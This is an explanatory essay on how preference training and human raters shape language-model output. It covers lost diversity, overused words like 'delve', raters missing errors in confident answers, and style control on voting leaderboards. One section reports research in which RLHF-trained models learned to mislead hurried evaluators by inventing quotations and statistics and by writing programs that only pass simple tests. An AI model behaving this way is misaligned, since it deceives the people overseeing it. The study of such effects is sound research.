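Much of the loss of variety can happen before a model is trained on any preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers release a copy of the model after each training stage. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preference pairs with DPO removed another 4%. In the "Instruct" version,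 which answers directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO removed 23%.

The preference pairs that Karouzos and colleagues describe also came from an automated method and GPT's judgements, not from human raters. Raters could still have had an indirect influence. The Think version's example answers came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct version learned from several GPT models. If human preferences had already narrowed the outputs of any of those models, the version trained on them would have learned the same narrowness.

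Some of the lost variety isn't worth keeping, because base models also produce a variety of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of Python problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For short stories, the base model's 16 outputs amounted to about seven distinct stories, and those from the finished models to fewer than three. An LLM judge still preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

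The stories also became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. In the Think version, the lexical variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the phrasing would probably have become more repetitive. By the calculation above, the typicality bias measured in HelpSteer should also have had little effect on texts as long as stories, unless β was very small.

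Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to narrow examples in supervised fine-tuning. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and recorded features such as the location and the main character's name. Models trained on more fine-tuning examples, and models that fitted those examples more closely, wrote less varied stories. Among models released by Meta and Qwen's developers, story variety increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in instruction-tuned models.

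More fine-tuning data can also have the opposite effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on people's answers to social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. Beforehand, three of the four gave much less varied survey answers than people did, while some wrote more varied programs than people did. With enough examples, the variety in both tasks moved towards the human level. The two sets of results are compatible if a model takes on the variety of its fine-tuning data, since training on more examples that are all similar would then make its output less varied.

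Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even when the reward doesn't depend on human taste. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model that was built to solve database problems in five styles, then trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. Afterwards, most of its answers to each problem were in a single style. The model kept more of its styles when the researchers changed the mathematical form of the penalty for drifting from its starting point.

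Theoretical work attributes the loss of diversity to the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, even the optimal solution tends to be concentrated under common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal rewards for all correct answers. In practice, the loss is sometimes small. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

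Training on human preferences does not always reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues found it made summaries less diverse but made no meaningful difference to diversity when models followed general instructions.

Zhang and colleagues accept that algorithms contribute to mode collapse, but describe typicality bias as a fundamental and central cause. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that raters choose probable text somewhat more often and that this could add to the several other causes of mode collapse. A direct test would train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers are equally typical, then compare the variety of their outputs.

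### The case of "delve"

Overused words look like a simpler case of raters' tastes shaping a model. In biomedical abstracts on PubMed, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had spread in this way for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. These words weren't especially common in the likely training data they checked, such as Wikipedia and news texts. Juzek and Ward also found no support for a popular theory that "delve" came from raters who spoke Nigerian English.

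To test whether raters liked the words, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT, one with several of the 21 words and one without. Overall, the participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, they chose the other about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward thought that some participants had learned to associate the word with AI. They also saw a flaw in their method, because telling a model to use "surpasses" in an abstract that compares nothing is likely to make the abstract worse.

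In the follow-up, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) let the words occur naturally. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2, one with preference training and one without, continue thousands of abstracts, and scored each word by how much more often the trained version used it. "Nuanced" scored highest, with 51.4 uses per million words in the trained version and 0.6 in the other. The trained version then wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They discarded abstracts containing "delve" or other notorious words, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had a much higher total score than the other.

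Researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire. After the researchers removed careless participants and hasty answers, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

Juzek and Ward consider this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives 52.4%. They report a very small p-value for it, but that p-value comes from comparing 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%. The regression's reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 49% to 56%. Because this range includes 50%, the experiment suggests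 a slight preference but does not establish one.

Optimisation can amplify even a slight preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract by about 2.6. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, and raters did not seem to like it. In pairs where the higher-scoring abstract contained the word, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that abstract, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after the experiment and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have put people off by standing out. If so, today's ratings are poor evidence of what raters liked before these words became notorious.

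Another weakness of the comparison between the two Llama versions is that the trained version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward say this isn't known to make models overuse words, but the Olmo 3 results show that it can change a model's output a great deal before preference training begins.

Typicality bias also does not explain the overused words well. "Nuanced" and "delve" were rare in the base model's output and in human abstracts. Someone who preferred text to which a base model assigns the highest probability would usually choose a more common word. If raters did favour such words, they probably had another reason. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of good writing, or that younger raters may prefer vocabulary that was already becoming fashionable.

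Neither experiment tested the effect of familiarity itself, although "delve" went from rare to common within a few years. They didn't vary how often participants had met the words before, or compare people who had seen them often with people who hadn't. A participant who avoids "delve" may be tired of reading it, or may just have heard that chatbots use it.

An experimenter could separate familiarity from quality by randomly assigning people to read answers in one of two styles for a week, then having everyone judge the same pairs of outputs. Differences in quality could not then explain why the two groups voted differently. Zajonc used the same logic when he varied which nonsense words each group saw most often. No study of this kind seems to exist for preference ratings of model outputs. Its result would be hard to predict, because a week of reading might make people fond of a style or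 tired of it.

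## Do fluent and confident answers hide errors from raters?

A preference for common phrasing may only make a model dull. Favouring answers that sound fluent or confident could do more harm, because those answers can be wrong. Suppose a rater picks a descaling answer containing the firm but mistaken claim that the kettle needs no rinsing afterwards. The rater may have missed the mistake, or noticed it and forgiven it because the rest of the answer was better. Or they may have thought that looking it up was too much trouble, and taken the firm tone as a sign that the writer knew.

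Each explanation leads to the same vote, but experiments can distinguish between them. Raters who forgive errors can still point them out when asked, unlike raters who miss them. Raters who rely on tone to save effort should do so less when checking is easy.

### Confident tone and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, or gave no instruction about style. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, and another group marked errors in them. The three researchers also marked errors in 300 of the outputs. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding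 refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. Complex vocabulary did not have this effect. Crowd workers reported errors about equally often in complex and simple outputs, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

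The instructions asked crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many of them probably didn't. However, cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the errors in assertive outputs may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to tone. The researchers' own percentages are also rough, because the 300 outputs were divided among five kinds of instruction. Each percentage comes from at most 60 outputs, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven outputs.

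Outputs that people found more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward assertiveness, or that good answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this observation preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

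A later experiment separated tone from content more cleanly. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 crowd workers one explanation each, justifying a model's moral verdict on a situation described in a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. The researchers then varied the tone by swapping a few words, such as "might" and "perhaps" for "definitely" and "without doubt", and checked that this didn't change the length. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

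Confident wording lowered the odds that a participant reported an error to about 0.61 times the odds with neutral wording. If half the readers of a neutral explanation reported an error, about 38% of the readers of a confident one would. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so participants didn't seem to find the confident explanations more convincing.

Errors were fairly easy to check for in this experiment. Participants could find a contradiction by reading the explanation, and an invented detail by comparing it with the picture. So a confident tone may reduce scrutiny even when checking is easy. But it isn't clear that the tone made people worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, because the estimate also covers the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of participants reported an error that wasn't there. Confident wording could have made people more reluctant to report any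 error, real or imagined.

The kind of error made a larger difference than the tone did. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. A rater may therefore be more likely to overlook a missing rinsing step than a false statement about rinsing. These participants had also just read a question asking whether there was an error, and most people who compare two answers aren't asked that.

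### Do raters forgive the errors they see?

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly, with minor or major factual errors, and with the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer had versions of about 100 and 50 words, and the researchers edited answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. The judges were 377 American crowd workers, 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country (whom Wu and Aji call experts), and two language models. The judges compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie.

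Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale that chess players use. Converted back into probabilities, with a tie counting as half a win, they imply the following:

| How often the first answer should win | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct, against long with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Long and correct, against short and correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
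| Short and correct, against long with major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |

The crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short answer with none. Careless clicking can't fully explain this, because it would move every figure towards 50%. The crowd workers' preference for long answers, which a rater can spot without reading them, was almost as strong as the experts', and only their preference for correct answers was much weaker.

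Many of the major errors were also absurd. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could doubt that advice without looking anything up. The interface made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before they could vote, but most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers, so some may have skimmed.

Wu and Aji then had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963), while the experts put the same answers about 250 points apart. This is fairly strong evidence that the crowd workers missed most of the errors, because if they had noticed the errors and forgiven them, they should still have given those answers lower accuracy ratings. The experts noticed many more errors and penalized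 them, preferring long answers with grammatical mistakes to long answers with major factual errors by more than 200 points. The title *Style Over Substance* therefore describes the crowd workers better than the experts.

The language models found most major errors but were more lenient about small ones. GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct answers. Newer LLM judges also seem to respond to fluency. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that almost all the judges were less likely to accept a model's answer when four true statements were inserted to break up the reasoning before it.

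The evidence that people forgive errors they notice is weaker. Before they varied tone, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with ten kinds of error in 900 outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had much less influence. One group gave the scores and another marked the errors, so the scorers may have cared less about facts than about getting an answer, or they may not have noticed the factual errors. When people had to look for errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely. Looking probably helped them notice some errors, but they may also have taken the list of error types as a guide to what should matter.

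Even the errors raters report are an imperfect measure of the errors they notice. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. These answers should have been as factually accurate as any others, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these answers, perhaps because an answer they already disliked seemed more likely to be wrong. This is the same kind of halo effect that psychologists found for attractive people, but based on relevance instead of looks.

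Park and colleagues come closest to measuring whether raters forgive errors they notice, because they asked the same people about errors and about agreement. A planted contradiction raised the share of participants who reported an error by about 54 percentage points and lowered average agreement by 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. If only the people who noticed the contradiction changed their rating, they lowered it by about 1.3 points on average. They marked the explanation down for the error, but many may still have agreed with the verdict. That is reasonable for a moral question, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Raters have less reason to forgive a contradiction in a practical answer, such as one about descaling.

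People who compare two answers can also notice something odd in one and choose it anyway. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports where annotators looked as they read. In one example, a user wanted flavourings for beef patties, and an annotator's attention settled on a reply's claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator chose that reply. They may have forgiven the remark or enjoyed it. One example can't show how common this is.

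### When checking costs too much

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a reward that resembles the judgement of hurried people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Arena. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs, and the researchers rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests, because in a pilot the tests people wrote themselves were mostly simple.

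They then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program in Python. Each judged whether outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The second pair of columns counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
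|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved them more often. When a model was trained with the first reward model, people judged its answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

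Leniency can't explain this, because raters were asked only whether the answer was correct, and they earned more money for a right judgement than for a wrong one. They also tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spending slightly longer testing the trained model's programs.

Raters didn't have enough time to check the answers properly, at least in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so raters had to rely largely on the model's argument. The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were sometimes obviously inconsistent, for example starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. The trained model argued more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence. In one case it invented quotations containing economic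 statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right.

The arguments differed in substance as well as style, so the experiment doesn't isolate a surface feature. Fluency doesn't explain the programming results, because the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the untrained model's. People couldn't follow these programs, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The successful errors all got past people's usual checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained model misled people far less often.

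These models were small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters. The time limit was also the same throughout, so the results don't show how much a longer limit would have reduced the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons annotators may rely on superficial features, but offers no experimental result to support this. In an older fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who took longer were hardly more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.1 between time and accuracy. Extra time could still help, since people may take longer over claims they find difficult.

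If people use a model's stated confidence in place of checking its answers, they should depend on it heavily when they can't check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) put participants in this position by asking them to estimate how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, and the instructions for the trivia questions forbade looking anything up. The researchers kept each answer the same but varied whether the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none.

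The 179 participants in this experiment were more confident in an answer when the model said it was sure or gave a longer explanation, though length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The difference could easily be chance, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a companion experiment, the models' own probabilities, which participants never saw, would have been higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

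Relying on expressed confidence can be reasonable. Steyvers and colleagues also selected the ratings in which the model's wording matched its internal probability, so that it said "I am sure" mainly when that probability was high. Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in this subset. As Reber and Unkelbach argue for fluency, the usefulness of expressed confidence depends on its source, and it can't help raters identify errors if a model sounds sure of everything.

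In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges in which a "helper" gave instructions for a puzzle and a "worker" reported placing the pieces, then judged whether the latest move was right. Those who saw only a generic message accepted 78% of the wrong moves, while those who could see the board accepted 30%. When the board was hidden but the worker's message was hedged, participants accepted 36%. They also distinguished better between right and wrong moves, so they weren't just rejecting more moves overall.

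This is the most direct evidence that people go by tone when they can't easily check. In another condition, the message described the move more fully but without hedging, and acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%. In Steyvers's experiment, by contrast, more explanation raised confidence. The results may differ because participants could compare a description of the move with the instruction, whereas most of them couldn't verify an explanation of a physics problem.

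How much effort checking takes also depends on where the evidence is. *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted two kinds of mistake in a model's advice on everyday decisions. Some advice broke a requirement in the participant's own brief, and some misreported a fact from the supporting sources. In the pilot, participants caught so few of the factual errors that the main study omitted this kind of mistake.

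Lack of time doesn't explain every missed error. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored a model's answers over several rounds and explained their scores. They were more satisfied with deeper answers that had more references, even when the quality was questionable, and dense information hid contradictions and factual errors. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often this happened, but it suggests that a long list of references can reassure people even when they have ample opportunity to check them.

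### The same words, read and heard

Unlike most of these experiments, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) kept the words identical and changed only whether people read or heard them. It used 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with language models. A speech program read the answers aloud in a neutral voice. The study randomly assigned 94 American raters to text or audio, and they scored answers from 1 to 100. Each answer got about nine ratings in each form.

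Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Ratings are noisy, so two groups of nine people would sometimes disagree even if both read the text. The reliability of the average scores was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. If the medium made no difference and the gap between two answers' scores were equally reliable, the groups should have agreed on about 78% of prompts. That estimate is probably too high, since a difference between two noisy scores is usually less reliable than either score. If the gap had a reliability of 0.5 in both groups, the expected agreement would be 67%, which is above the observed 53% even with a margin of error of about ten points.

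This result doesn't fit the simple surface term b·s. Both answers in a pair were in the same medium, so s_A and s_B were equal and the term should have cancelled out. Hearing the answers must have affected the ratings of some answers more than others. A statistical model of the individual ratings supports this, because the effect of the medium varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

One answer's advantage in text may have been its length. Longer answers got higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers. Listeners can't skim an answer or see how long it is, so they may have been less able to treat length as a sign of quality. The evidence that length affected readers more is weak (p = 0.045), and the difference varied with the voice used in follow-up experiments. In their written reasons, readers more often mentioned detail, while listeners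 more often mentioned the user and whether the answer helped. Both groups also favoured the answer that came second.

The experiment had no planted errors and no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether readers or listeners judged better. Much of the disagreement came from the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, where the preferred answer changed for 68%. Listeners had to read that conversation on the screen before hearing the answers, which may have made the connection harder to follow. Readers and listeners disagreed on 35% of the 60 prompts that stood on their own, which noisy ratings alone might explain.

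## How much do formatting and length move votes?

Experiments on a few hundred raters can show that tone or length affects people's judgement, but not how much presentation matters when people ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. Public voting sites have hundreds of thousands of such votes. Nobody varied the presentation of those answers on purpose, so researchers have to estimate its influence statistically. They usually use style control, which adds measured surface features to the Bradley–Terry model.

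### How style control works

A voting site uses the Bradley–Terry model to give a score to each language model, instead of to each answer. With style control, the predicted result of a vote between models A and B is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δf)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. For each surface feature f, such as length or the number of bold phrases, Δf is the difference between the two answers, measured in standard deviations. The weight γ_f is the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, and Σ sums the contributions of all the features. If every γ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If γ for bold text is positive, the answer with more bold text tends to win when two equally strong models are compared.

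The site fits all the βs and γs at once, using the same kind of loss that developers use to train reward models, and then ranks the models by β. Suppose model A beats model B in 56% of votes, and A's answers are always about one standard deviation longer. A 56% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. If γ for length is 0.25, length accounts for the whole difference, and the two models' adjusted scores are about equal. Leaderboards often multiply β by about 174, so a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, the adjustment reduces A's lead by about 43 points.

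In the kettle example, votes alone couldn't separate a taste for lists from the quality of answers with lists. Style control handles this by assuming that all of a model's answers are equally good apart from their measured features. If a model that usually writes long answers wins less often with its short ones, the fitted γ for length goes up. But the longer answers may also contain more useful information, in which case γ includes some real quality, and the adjustment removes it.

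### From Chatbot Arena to current leaderboards

Style control for model rankings began at Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in August 2024. Users had noticed that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their experience suggested. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang examined this in *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, the research group behind the site. They adjusted for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use to format text.

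They divided each difference by the total for the two answers before standardising it. A 20-token gap therefore becomes 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. If two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031, and each would raise a 50% chance of winning to less than 51%. When the researchers left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length.

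Adjusting for both length and Markdown moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for Markdown alone, so plain formatting had probably lowered the model's ranking more than brevity had. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first throughout. LMSYS acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better, and planned randomised trials to address this.

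Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* gives this as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, since it is easy to add features to it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two more features, the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its ranking of models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style seemed to affect those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

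In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two biases unrelated to formatting. The site had begun to interrupt some one-to-one chats and ask the user to choose between replies from two randomly selected models. Users favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured replies from models made by the same company as the one they had been talking to.

The second bias is what we would expect if people come to like a style as they get used to it. However, users choose their model for a one-to-one chat, so many of them may have liked that company's style from the start. It may also be easier for a model to continue a conversation that a similar model began. The changelog doesn't include the size of either bias.

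### What 137,293 French votes show

The most detailed recent analysis of this kind is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, where people put questions to two anonymous models and can continue the conversation before voting. The July 2026 release contains 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. The researchers reconstructed the text on screen at the time of each vote, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

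They measured 13 features, which covered length, five kinds of formatting, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they mainly divided the number of different words in each stretch of 50 words by 50, then averaged the results. A stretch with 40 different words scores 0.8. Unlike a count over the whole answer, this average hardly depends on the answer's length.

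The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in a feature changes an answer's odds of winning, after adjusting for the strength of the models. The joint model includes all 13 features and uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | In the joint model | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |
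| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% | 50.4% |

The last column uses the joint model. An answer with a 50% chance of winning has odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 11% makes them 1.11 to 1, or a 52.6% chance (1.11/2.11). Stronger answers gain less, so one that would have won 80% of the time would now win 81.6%.

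These advantages are small, but they compound. An answer one standard deviation ahead in each of bold text, length and variety of vocabulary has 1.11 × 1.083 × 1.168 = 1.40 times the odds of winning, or a 58% chance against an otherwise equal answer.

The estimated effect of each kind of formatting depends heavily on what else is in the regression. Lists seem to matter a good deal when analysed alone, but their effect in the joint model is too small to distinguish from zero. Answers with lists also tend to be long and to have headers and bold text, so it is hard to tell from the votes which of these features people respond to. The estimates for bold text and variety of vocabulary were the most robust. In votes between randomly chosen models, for instance, the joint estimates were 12.4% for bold text and 16.0% for variety.

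The 8.3% figure probably understates the importance of length. The joint model also includes a simpler measure of vocabulary, the number of different words in the whole answer divided by its total word count. This ratio falls automatically as an answer gets longer, because words like "the" and "water" repeat. In the joint model, answers with a lower ratio did much better, so the ratio has probably absorbed part of the advantage of length.

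Extra length also matters more in short answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. Extra length can add steps the user needs to a one-sentence answer about descaling, but it probably adds little the user needs to an answer that already has eight paragraphs.

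Length had the largest effect at Chatbot Arena and bold text had the largest at Compar:IA, but the two studies measured the features differently. Compar:IA's researchers standardised the raw difference between the two answers, without first dividing it by their total as Chatbot Arena did, and they warn against comparing the coefficients. The answers rated at Compar:IA were also in another language and came from newer models.

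### Is formatting more useful for some requests?

Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised an answer's odds of winning in all 14 subjects they examined, by between 15% (education) and 64% (politics and government). This is what we would expect if voters simply liked the look of formatting. Some of the subject groups are small, so their order is uncertain.

The type of task made more difference. Code blocks raised the odds of winning a vote by 13% when people asked for code and lowered them by 6% when they asked for a piece of writing. Bold text raised the odds by 39% for advice. For translations, the estimate was −12%, though the margin of error includes zero. Bold text may help people who want advice find the main points, but it has little use in a translation if the original had none. These differences suggest voters reward formatting partly because it helps them. However, the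 sorting by task was rough because it relied on keywords, and about a third of requests didn't fit any category.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In a model with only the formatting features, it raised the odds of winning a vote by 30.1% when people voted after one question and by 7.4% when they voted after several. In the joint model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

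Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers may guide voters who have little else to judge by. After several questions, a voter also knows how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This explanation would fit the finding that the attractiveness halo weakens when people know more about a person. But voters choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who asked several questions may have had different needs from the start.

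The way the study counts bold phrases could also explain part of the drop. It adds them up across all of a model's replies, so a difference of ten might be spread over four replies and be less noticeable than in a single one. Variety of vocabulary is an average, so it doesn't grow with the number of replies. The counting method can't be the whole explanation, because list items are also added up over a conversation, and the effect of lists barely changed.

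### Small effects and large changes in rank

Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the surface features improved predictions of individual votes only slightly. A regression on the models' strengths and the formatting features predicted 63.5% of the votes correctly, and adding length and the language features raised this to 64.2%.

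The two results are compatible because models have consistent habits. A model that uses more bold text than its rivals in nearly every answer gets a small advantage in nearly every vote, which raises its score. Many models also have similar scores, so a shift of 20 or 30 points can move a model up many places. The adjusted and unadjusted scores still had a correlation of 0.93.

Models that win more also format more, perhaps because formatting wins votes, or because the companies that build the best models also train them to write well-organised answers. This is why it matters that the regression includes the models' strengths. Without them, the estimated effect of bold text in the joint model was 29.1% instead of 11.0%.

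If formatting sways voters without reflecting ability, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to the models' actual abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use people's votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and covered 38 of the models. The unadjusted ranking correlated with this index at 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for all 13 features lowered it to 0.635.

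Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the other six benchmarks, but none of those drops was large enough to rule out chance. The seven drops together may be weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the same models appear in several comparisons. The benchmarks also measure skills such as graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, which have little to do with everyday requests like asking for a recipe. The results therefore don't show that the unadjusted ranking is better, but they also don't support the idea that style control reveals which models are more capable.

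Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th place to 27th, well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12th, although the Pro model scores much higher on the Epoch index. It also moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled ranking more believable, but the index can't be used to confirm that these last two moves were improvements, because neither model was among those matched to it.

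Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings. They also recommend showing people the same content with different formatting, which is close to what LMSYS had planned two years earlier. Another weakness of the data is that the votes have no user identifiers, so the margins of error are too narrow if a few enthusiasts cast thousands of votes.

### Do voters want variety or familiar text?

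The preference for a varied vocabulary seems to conflict with the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer, where raters favoured text to which a base model assigned high probability. Repetition makes text easier to predict. Once an answer has mentioned "white vinegar" three times, a base model will assign a higher probability to a fourth mention than to a new word. We might therefore expect raters who favour probable text to prefer a narrower vocabulary.

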